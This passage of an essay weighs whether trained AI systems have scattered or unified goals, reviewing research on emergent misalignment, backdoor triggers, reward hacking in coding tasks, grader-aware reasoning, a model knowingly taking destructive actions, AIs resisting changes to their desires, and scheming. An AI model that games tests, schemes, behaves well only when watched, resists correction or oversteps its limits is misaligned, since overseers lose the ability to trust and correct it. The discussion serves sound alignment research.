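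Byrnes thinks this works because the brain updates its learned idea of a person only when its inborn detectors show that someone is there. At other times, that idea still triggers compassion but doesn't update, so people don't gradually unlearn compassion by thinking about those who are absent. An AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour has no such protection. If it breaks a rule undetected and receives a reward, training makes it more likely to break the rule again.

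This account of compassion is speculative. It is also hard to reconcile with Pope and Turner's explanation of why people do so little for distant strangers. Perhaps compassion fades with distance but doesn't disappear. If so, it is less tied to particular situations than a drive to grab juice, and the reason is something inborn that current AI training doesn't copy.

### Reading before reward

A baby receives rewards long before she can understand a sentence, whereas a language model is first trained on a vast amount of human text. Pope thinks this text makes AIs more like people than their learning process alone would, because the data matter more than the details of the network. He also thinks people may vary more, relative to future AIs, than one might expect, because their lives differ so much, while developers mostly train AIs on the same human writing.

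Byrnes agrees that both people and language models imitate, but he thinks they do it in fundamentally different ways. A model that has only been pretrained imitates by outputting the words it predicts will come next, without any rewards and without having to want anything. A person who watches someone wave can also predict how the wave will look, but her brain has to send commands to her arm before she can wave back. She waves back because past rewards have made her want to.

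Byrnes also thinks the brain keeps expectations and desires clearly separate, whereas a pretrained model doesn't distinguish expecting a word from wanting it. Belrose denies that the brain's separation is clean, since people mix up beliefs and desires all the time. Another reader supported her with the example of police officers who are so focused on possibly having to shoot that they fire after the suspect has surrendered. The officers seem to be acting out the scene they expected rather than doing what they want. But even if people sometimes act out their expectations like this, a pretrained model always does.

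According to Pope, language models predict text but don't want to. If they did, a model that believed it could influence its future training data would choose text that was easy to predict. When people tell a model in a prompt that it has this influence, it instead chooses whatever suits the character the prompt describes.

The choice depends on the situation, as shard theory would predict, but reward didn't cause this dependence. Pretraining taught the model to continue many kinds of text in different ways, which makes scattered behaviour more likely, at least before later training. Scattered behaviour in a language model would therefore only weakly support the claim that reward creates scattered values.

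Human text also contains revenge plots, business plans and stories about politicians who hide their ambitions. From it, a model learns how people act both on impulse and in pursuit of a single aim for years. Pretraining therefore supplies the concepts a schemer would need, even if it doesn't give the model a motive to scheme.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that knowing about a motive is different from having it. They argue that a model can predict what a friendly person will say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk. The essay on selective breeding accepts this for models that have only been pretrained, which can imitate hostile characters as well as kind ones. But it argues that later training can connect concepts to behaviour. For example, a model may learn to recognise a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question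 it.

The most common failure in such cases is that the model agrees with the user's delusion. The essay attributes this to another aim of training, making people enjoy talking to the model. The tendencies produced by the two aims conflict much like the drives in Pope and Turner's account, but here the developers rewarded both. So even when developers choose the rewards, they can create competing drives by accident.

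### Learning that stops

Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that deep learning has separate phases for training and use, while human learning seems to have no such division. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI learns fully continuously, because an AI's knowledge stays the same after training. A language model can use what it reads in a conversation, but this doesn't change its parameters.

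Byrnes gives the example of a scientist who spends ten minutes on a hard question. What she works out in the first five minutes permanently changes the connections in her brain, and her thinking in the next five depends on those changes. He thinks this kind of learning undermines Belrose and Pope's hope of testing AIs in repeatable experiments. If an AI learned all the time, reading the morning newspaper would change it slightly, so earlier test results would be open to question.

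Belrose answered that developers could test this learning by letting the AI learn in different environments and watching what happens. She acknowledged that learning during use is less stable, but said the instability would hurt the AI's abilities as well as its values. To worry about control in particular, we would need a reason to think its values would suffer more, and in ways tests wouldn't detect. This is a reasonable reply for changes that take hours or days. The effects of years of experience are harder to test, and Byrnes later said this was the comparison he had in mind.

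*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two kinds of learning in the brain. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates her world model without changing her desires, while someone who tries a new hobby and enjoys it acquires a new desire. Byrnes expects that if an AI kept updating its desires in the second way, they would match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback might eventually learn to force people to give that feedback.

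Stopping the updates would prevent this, but it would also preserve whatever desires the AI had at the time. In a language model, fixed parameters probably make scattered values more likely to last. A person can spend decades finding out where conflicting drives lead and reconciling them. A model can reason about a conflict in one conversation, but it will usually face the same conflict unchanged in the next.

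Fixed parameters could also make scheming easier to sustain. Carlsmith points out that training may keep changing a schemer's goals, but once training ends, there are no further updates to change them until someone trains the model again.

An AI that learned continuously might try to stop its own learning. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he foresees that he would abandon the campaign. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks AIs with plans for the distant future will usually resist changes to their desires, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. People often welcome the ways they change as they get older, and an AI with several kinds of desire might too. Such an AI could therefore be easier to correct, though a single strong long-term aim might be enough to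 make it resist.

Byrnes thinks Belrose and Pope's essay wouldn't apply to the AI he worries about, partly because that AI would learn continuously, as brains do. He expects the most powerful systems to resemble brains in other ways too, with a world model and a separate mechanism for desires. He asked them to say clearly that they would disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to work that way, though they could write a new one about such AI.

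Belrose, speaking only for herself, flatly denied that their arguments depend on AI resembling a language model. She thinks the arguments hold as long as developers adjust the AI's internals directly rather than just offering it incentives. Even if developers could only give the AI instructions, she thinks they would be better off than people trying to influence other people, because they could run many controlled experiments.

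Belrose's reply supports claims about control better than it supports predictions about values. Developers could adjust the parameters of a brain-like AI too, but if it learned mostly from its own experience, it might have much less human text to imitate. Its values would then depend more on the reward function, which Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write. Such an AI would learn much as a person does but could have very different values.

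### Growing up among equals

Children learn how to treat others among people who can hit back, walk away or tell someone. A language model learns from developers and graders who have nearly complete power over it, so it might learn different lessons even from the same rewards.

In the discussion of Pope's objections to Yudkowsky, one reader argued that people already have a strategy for learning values from those around them, including their parents. A kind upbringing works partly because the child has that strategy. If an AI lacks it, treating the AI like a child won't necessarily give it a child's values.

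In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AI might not stay honest even if developers gave it humanlike social drives. He writes that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI that became far more powerful than everyone else might have no realistic chance of getting caught. If human honesty depends on that chance, the AI's honesty could collapse.

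Byrnes also gives the other side. People can take pride in being honest, and some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they couldn't manipulate into approving. Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But people often go wrong when they have unchecked power or no social contact, and Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. Lee is only one example, and he still had colleagues and rivals, so his case can't settle what a system without equals would do.

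Having an overseer probably makes the drives of today's models vary less from one situation to another. A child learns to behave differently with parents, friends, teachers and bullies, whereas graders often apply the same guidelines to every conversation. But graders can reward only what they can see, so a model could learn to behave differently when nobody is likely to check its work, for example by cutting corners. Such a drive would be as situational as any shard, and especially hard to find.

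Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so we can't add them up. The directions below are judgements about current language models:

| Difference | In a brain | In a language model | Scattered values in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit assignment | Mostly local rules, still in dispute | Exact calculation for every parameter | Somewhat less likely |
| Source of reward | Many inborn signals, some tied to the body | A few scores that developers choose | Less likely |
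| Learning before reward | Very little | A vast amount of human text | More likely, at least at first |
| Length of learning | A whole lifetime | Ends before use | More likely to last |
| Social setting | Many people of similar power | Overseers with shared guidelines | Less likely, except between checked and unchecked work |

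## Do language models have scattered or unified values?

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned a single game. Language models do thousands of kinds of work, so they are a much better test of step 3, the prediction that trained networks will have diffuse, situational values.

If step 3 is right, a language model should make different trade-offs in different settings, depending on what training reinforced in similar settings. If the model instead has unified goals, its trade-offs should stay much the same when the setting or the wording changes.

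A model's answers could also vary arbitrarily, like the choices of a person who decides by flipping a coin. That person doesn't have situational values in the way that someone who is generous with friends and stingy with strangers does. Unstable answers therefore support shard theory only if they change with something that could plausibly have mattered in training.

### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence for unified values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

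The researchers then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain all of a model's choices at once. In their formula, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns the result into a probability. If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If a model's preferences are inconsistent, no set of utilities will predict its choices well.

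The larger the model, the better the scores predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random between each pair.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence of unity than the lack of circular preferences because it compares answers to two kinds of question, though those answers often differed.

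This is good evidence that large models have consistent preferences within one kind of questionnaire. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the situation changes, because nearly every question had the same form. Averaging over the two orders also hides some instability, since a model that always answered "A" would have looked indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

A model can have separate values about parrots, paintings and property rights and still make the same trade-offs between them every time, so a consistent ranking doesn't require a single aim.

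Larger models were more like inconsistent people in how they valued delayed money. The researchers had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum, up to $30,000, one to 60 months later. Among models that answered consistently enough to produce a curve, a hyperbola fit the answers better as model size increased. A hyperbola can also explain people's inconsistent choices between $500 and $505.

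### Adding a neutral answer

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If *a* is the same for two countries, ten lives in one are worth one life in the other when their values of *b* differ by a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. If *a* is small because the model hardly distinguishes between one life and ten, even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

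Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, much as before. But it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

The neutral answer may not reveal what GPT-4o really values. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when someone asks outright, and they considered the pattern in its forced choices more revealing. A shard theorist could say that training strongly reinforced treating lives as equal, and that weaker associations determine the model's choice only when that answer isn't available. This may be right, but such an explanation is easy to think of after seeing the result.

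Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They sometimes reversed the order of the possible answers and sometimes asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

In another experiment, the models judged job applications. GPT-4o had rewritten 600 cover letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating the letters sometimes changed their preferences a great deal. Telling them to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also made a clear difference for three of the six pairs of tones. However, preferences about hierarchy hardly depended on either instruction.

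These results only partly support step 3. A career coach and a hiring manager are in different situations, and a model could have learned to want different things in each role. But a sensible drive wouldn't depend on whether "very important" is at the top or bottom of a list, so that result looks more like the coin. Survey format affects people's answers too, and the researchers didn't give people the same altered surveys, so we can't tell whether the models were less stable than people. The models are also about two years old.

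*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a more recent test that is less like a questionnaire. In a message to the model, a user says that a coin flip will decide its next task. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it, the coin came up heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its later training gave both results about equal probability.

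Developers train a model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but here Claude was writing the user's. So its preference affected its output in a setting quite unlike the ones where training had formed that preference, which is hard to explain with a narrow drive. But all of the tasks were ones Claude strongly likes or dislikes. An aversion to harmful requests might explain the result, and that aversion could be very general even if the rest of the model's values aren't unified.

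### Bad code and bad character

If training creates narrow drives, teaching a model a bad habit in one kind of task shouldn't affect it much elsewhere. Betley and colleagues tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on answers that contained insecure code. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained this way may say that it wants to harm people or take over the world, even though the fine-tuning was only about code.

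*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented insecure code as educational. So the effect of training on insecure code can depend on why the model seems to be writing it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the spread from insecure code and from examples of reward hacking. It even produced the spread from examples of strange taste, in which the model said it enjoyed things like "out-of-tune recorder solos". Those answers were harmless, but the model still became more likely to give harmful answers to other questions.

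They then limited the spread by adding an instruction during training that asked for the unwanted trait, and removing the instruction afterwards. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Similarly, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code.

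The instruction has to describe the trait. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that only mentioned writing code didn't.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model, so training changes it less. Training on an example answer has much the same effect as rewarding it, so the small policy that learned to grab juice shows how this could work. The first grab had a probability of 0.5, and rewarding it raised each active weight by 0.5. If an instruction to grab had already raised the probability to 0.9, each weight would have risen by only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Weights active in every situation would then hardly change, and once the instruction was removed, the policy would behave much as it did before training.

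These experiments count against a simple version of step 3, in which each drive is active only in situations like those that formed it. But they don't show that the new traits are active everywhere. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that followed an odd string of characters and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. This model misbehaved on a wide range of topics, but only when the string was present. A model that had received the protective instruction in training could still misbehave broadly if a later instruction told it that it writes insecure code. The researchers couldn't fully explain this result.

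So a trait in a language model can cover many topics and still depend on a single cue. Such a trait is still a kind of contextual drive, but it is much harder to predict where it will be active. Someone looking at examples of insecure code would not have guessed that the drive would also be active in conversations about the future of humanity.

The models in all of these experiments learned by imitating example answers, not by reinforcement learning, so the results show how far a learned trait can spread, but not whether rewarding a model for the same behaviour would spread it as far.

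### One character or many?

Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, think that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate a huge number of characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach the model, they ask what sort of character would give the answer in it. For example, someone who inserts security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, but someone who does it on request may just be helpful.

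They compare this to praising a child, who learns to be a bully if the praise is for bullying but learns to act if the praise is for playing a bully in the school play.

This explains the spread from insecure code better than a collection of separate drives does. It also explains a stranger result: a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states. No obvious drive connects the two, but a nineteenth-century writer might well have used those names and counted 38 states. The recorder solos fit less well. Perhaps a character who claims to enjoy them would also say outrageous things for effect, but that would have been hard to predict.

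Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang and others, who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made it behave better. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns for other character traits. The bad behaviour therefore seems to draw on something the model learned from human writing, not only on a new habit that the extra training created.

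If this account is right, broad spread is a sign of one learned character, not one goal. Most characters in books want many things, and a model that imitates a person convincingly should be generous in one scene and petty in another. The account therefore predicts more consistency than a simple version of shard theory does, but much less than a single hidden aim would produce.

The character a model plays can also change. In another study that Marks and colleagues describe, emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual pattern of activity as an assistant, and it then behaved less like one. A model could therefore have fairly unified values within each character, while the situation determines which character it plays.

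Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", then corrected itself and apologised. The model seems to have a strong habit of answering "no" to simple questions of this kind. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was trying to portray the Assistant and failed to combine two conflicting ideas about that character. A simpler explanation is that the answer came from a habit that had little to do with the rest of the model's character, much as shard theory would predict.

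Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, all of a model's goals belong to the characters it plays. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. They also describe a possibility in between, in which a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim. Someone who studied only the characters would miss what the system as a whole was doing.

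They think much heavier training after pretraining could make the account less accurate, though they hadn't noticed this by the end of 2025. One piece of evidence against the alien network is that, outside conversations, finished models mostly continue text much as they did before their later training, but the coin test is an exception.

### Right answers, wrong thoughts

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes a case where reinforcing a model's thoughts mattered more than reinforcing its final answers.

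The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to deliberately add a special case that produced the wrong result. The researchers told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated 28% of the time. They threw out the cheating answers, checked many of the remaining 146 by hand, and trained the model on these honest answers without the instruction to cheat.

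The model then cheated more on problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training examples, it cheated less.

The likely explanation is in the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In one case, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, and one test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered working around it, but then wrote a correct program. Training on this example reinforced both the honest answer and the thinking about how to pass a faulty test. For about a third of the honest answers, the reasoning included a stated intention to pass the tests.

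Turner, who supervised the project, considered this a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. But one reader pointed out that the model's reasoning was part of the text it learned to reproduce, so it isn't surprising that it reasoned that way more often. Turner's older claim was about the hidden computations inside a network, and training might produce the same text through different computations. Nobody had trained a model on the programs alone, which would help separate the two claims.

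The result also depended on how often the model cheated before training. The same training examples made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheat less. The examples' honest endings may have influenced GPT-4.1 more than their suspicious reasoning did. But in every model the researchers tried, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

Azarbal and colleagues don't think this is why leading models cheat today. But if the effect is common, even a perfect record of which answers developers rewarded wouldn't be enough to predict a model's values without the reasoning that led to those answers.

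### Thinking about the grader

Recent models often reason about how someone will grade their work. *Physics of RL* proposed that varied training makes this reasoning dominate. If so, it could unify a model's behaviour.

Developers now report on this in system cards, the safety and capability documents they publish with new models. Anthropic noted in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded. The effects on its behaviour seemed modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, also does this at a significant rate, sometimes without putting it into words.

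OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the written form of this "verbalized metagaming". *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did it in nearly every run of one test. The test was a honeypot, designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so good behaviour in it may be weak evidence of what Sol would do if it didn't expect to be graded.

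We can't infer what a model wants from the fact that it reasons about its grader. It might want a high score for its own sake, or it might treat the grading rules as a clue to what the user wants. A schemer would also think about its grader. A model that studies the grading rules isn't necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense either, since it may have no interest in tampering with the score itself.

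This kind of reasoning could even make behaviour depend more on the situation. A model that is careful only when it expects someone to check its work has one general strategy, but its behaviour will look as if it comes from two sets of values. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This looks like a conflict between two drives in which the drive to finish the task is stronger, but a model with one fixed set of priorities would act the same way if it ranked finishing the task above following the rules. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the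 ranking changes from one kind of task to another.

### When tasks get longer

Scheming requires a model to pursue the same aim through a long series of actions, so it matters whether models stay consistent over long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and comparing their mistakes. A model that pursues the wrong goal should tend to make the same mistake every time, while an incoherent model's mistakes should vary.

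They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For example, suppose a model writes the same program many times and passes a certain test 80% of the time. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.2. The average result is 0.8, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which makes the incoherence 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. If the model passes only 10% of the time, the error is 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the incoherence is 10%.

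Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But long attempts were still much more incoherent than short attempts at the same task, although they succeeded about as often. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

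The results for larger models were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their ability to identify the right destination improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

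The measure may exaggerate the incoherence of better models. In the example with a single test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that almost never fails counts as almost completely incoherent. But this can't explain the results about length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is evidence against the idea that models steadily pursue one hidden aim, but it isn't evidence for shards. A contextual drive should have much the same effect whenever the same situation comes up, but the models they tested often behaved differently when nothing important about the task had changed.

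The incoherence may also be fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An AI can't average over several attempts when it has only one chance to act, but it can often check its work or try again. The models in the study are also much weaker than Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The study has a more basic limit as a test for scheming, because all of its main measurements compare a model's results with an answer the researchers already knew to be right. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, more capable models will make consistent mistakes, because they will get better at what training rewarded. A schemer that behaved well during a test would give the right answers, so its hidden aim wouldn't appear in the errors.

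## Would scattered values mean that an AI has no real goals?

Step 4 of the argument infers from a network's scattered values that its "goal" is only a summary of its behaviour. But having no single overriding goal is easy to confuse with having no inner goals at all, or with not scheming. An AI could have dozens of real goals without an overriding one, and it could scheme for any of them.

Scattered values are good evidence against an overriding goal, although a single strategy of pleasing graders can look like several sets of values.

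Scattered values are not evidence against inner goals. Contextual drives, like the maze network's pull towards the cheese, are inner causes of behaviour, so someone who accepts shard theory can believe that an AI has many small but real goals. The drives are real whether or not we call them goals, and some people reasonably avoid the word because a system made of such drives would act very differently from one that maximises a single quantity.

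Belrose and Pope have other reasons for rejecting inner goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they mainly argue against the inference that training will probably produce a schemer because most possible goals would lead to scheming. They compare this to arguing that a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems probably won't learn to add. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all are badly wrong. Yet such networks do learn to add, so the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to what training will produce.

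A defender of counting could borrow a rule from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks we may treat possibilities as equally likely only when they concern whatever explains everything else. Under that rule, if goals explain behaviour, we could count goals without also having to count answers to sums. Belrose later explained that she and Pope attacked goal realism to block this reply. She said that if counting fails anyway, one's view of goal realism doesn't matter.

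Byrnes objected that addition is a poor comparison. Training corrects a network that adds wrongly, but an AI capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so those answers wouldn't rule out any goal. He agreed that the objection applies only to AIs that can scheme, which the agent in the coin game couldn't do.

### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce a separate goal slot because it would be inefficient. They quote Millidge, who points out that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another. It also can't use shortcuts that work only for the current goal. A chess program with a goal slot, for example, would need to be as good at losing as at winning. Belrose and Pope add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network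 for a task than by combining separately trained parts.

One critic answered that a system can develop distinct parts even if nobody trains them separately. For example, evolution selected whole animals, and they still developed distinct organs.

Whether flexibility is useful also depends on how many goals a system has to serve. It is wasted on a chess program, but a language model that works as an agent gets a new task with nearly every prompt, so it has to be able to pursue almost any goal. Millidge's argument is therefore weakest for the AIs that people worry about most. Still, such a model seems to get its goals mostly from the user's request, and being able to take on requested goals is different from having a permanent hidden one.

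An AI could also have inner goals without a goal slot. Another critic wasn't sure that people have anything like one, but thought that some change to a person's brain would clearly make them pursue different goals just as coherently.

### A hospital planner and a frog

Belrose and Pope also imagine a hospital that uses a language model to propose plans for operations. A classifier trained on past plans estimates how likely each new plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system has an explicit inner objective, but they don't think we should describe its goal as avoiding lawsuits, because what it does depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose.

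If the system compared an enormous number of plans, they expect it would pick something absurd, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery. The classifier has learned what safe plans usually look like, so it would rate a plan full of cleaning and checking as safer than one that involves blackmail.

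The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to predict what the system will do. The objective still matters, because the hospital would get different plans if engineers replaced the estimates of lawsuits with estimates of cost. The planner also has no model of how the hospital works or of how its plans are scored, whereas a schemer would use its world model to work out how to achieve its goals. Belrose and Pope expect more realistic inner searches to have the same basic dynamics. One critic agreed that an inner objective needn't correspond neatly to anything in the world, but expected training to make it correspond roughly. This seems likely for a system that has to succeed in many different situations.

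In the same discussion, one of the essay's authors suggested that internal search is almost always harmless, and that an AI could seek power without such search. If so, showing that an AI has no inner objective wouldn't show that the AI is safe.

The frog example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but small black dots in their habitat are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour one aim over the other, which he considered a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he wrongly assumed that there is an exact fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They argue that training has the same fairly easy job, and that an AI that behaves well in the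 situations it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

But someone could flick a black pellet past the frog and see whether it snaps. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the coin, and their agent's behavior fit "it goes right" much better than "it goes for the coin". One reader of the essay made a similar point about people, whose fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China. Evolution shaped human desires in conditions where they reliably led to children. Those conditions changed, and a very capable AI would probably change its own conditions too.

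In a footnote, Belrose and Pope state their view more carefully, writing that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. This is hard to dispute, but it makes their view much less reassuring. A schemer and an honest model might behave identically throughout training and differ only when they get a chance to take power. By the footnote's standard, they could have had different goals all along. A reductionist can therefore describe scheming as a pattern of behaviour that includes what the AI would do if it had the chance.

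A critic objected that this was behaviourism applied to language models, and that psychologists had good reasons to abandon behaviourism for people. One of the authors replied that the case for it is much stronger with AI, because formulas such as REINFORCE directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. However, these formulas work by changing the computations behind an action. In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, training a model on honest answers led it to cheat more, which suggests that what a model learns from an answer can depend on how it reached that answer.

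### Can anyone measure a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue, for reasons unrelated to scattered values, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

One existing measure treats a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering. Even if there is cheese and the mouse goes straight to it, we may not know whether it wants this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

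They also tried to identify networks' goals from their raw parameters. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to predict which task each network was trained on. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different parameters can serve the same goal.

This experiment is too simple to support such a broad conclusion. Researchers looked at the Sokoban network's activity while it played, and they could read and change its plans.

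Rajcic and Søgaard are right that what an AI's goal is depends partly on how finely we describe goals. The same is true of people, yet we can still predict that a hungry person will look for food. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, but they would rather study how AI agents behave in realistic simulations. This avoids the problem of defining goals, but a scheming AI that recognised the simulation might behave well in it.

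### Clean and messy goals

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith describes a range of possibilities between a goal slot and no goals. In a model with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the abilities that serve it. In a messy model, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction, and he suspects people are somewhere in the middle.

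People can plan for almost any task, and they often do a decent job the first time they try one. But the same person may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and grab one without thinking. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to stay somewhat messy too, because local rules are fast. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts might fail when trading cryptocurrency.

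He thinks messy goals are compatible with seeking power, and gives humans as an example. But he also thinks scheming may require cleaner goals than ordinary good behaviour does. A model can be helpful mostly out of habit, whereas a schemer is helpful because it has calculated that this will lead to power. It has to be ready to stop helping when its chance comes, so its good habits can't be completely fixed.

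Carlsmith also asks whether a messy schemer would do its work as well as other models. In one example, Bob, who cares deeply about animals, applies for a job on a factory farm so that he can give his pay to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but he loves the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be distracted by horror and will push the animals into their cages less violently. If an AI's values and abilities are mixed together in this way, a schemer might earn less reward than a model that likes its tasks, and training would then favour that model.

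This is an extreme example, as Carlsmith says, and spies can do good work for governments they despise. Bob's main problem is that he hates what the job involves. An AI that secretly wanted something unrelated to its work might write code as well as any other AI. We should expect a handicap like Bob's mainly in a schemer whose hidden values conflict with its everyday tasks.

### People with mixed drives still scheme

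People have many conflicting drives and still deceive and plot, which suggests that scattered values may not be enough to prevent an AI from scheming. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader pointed out that test-takers, job-seekers and politicians often misrepresent themselves to get ahead. The reader thought this was reason to take AI scheming seriously, but not to consider it highly likely. The reply was that people seem to have a kind of strategic reasoning that certain situations activate, and that whether AIs will develop it too is the question at issue.

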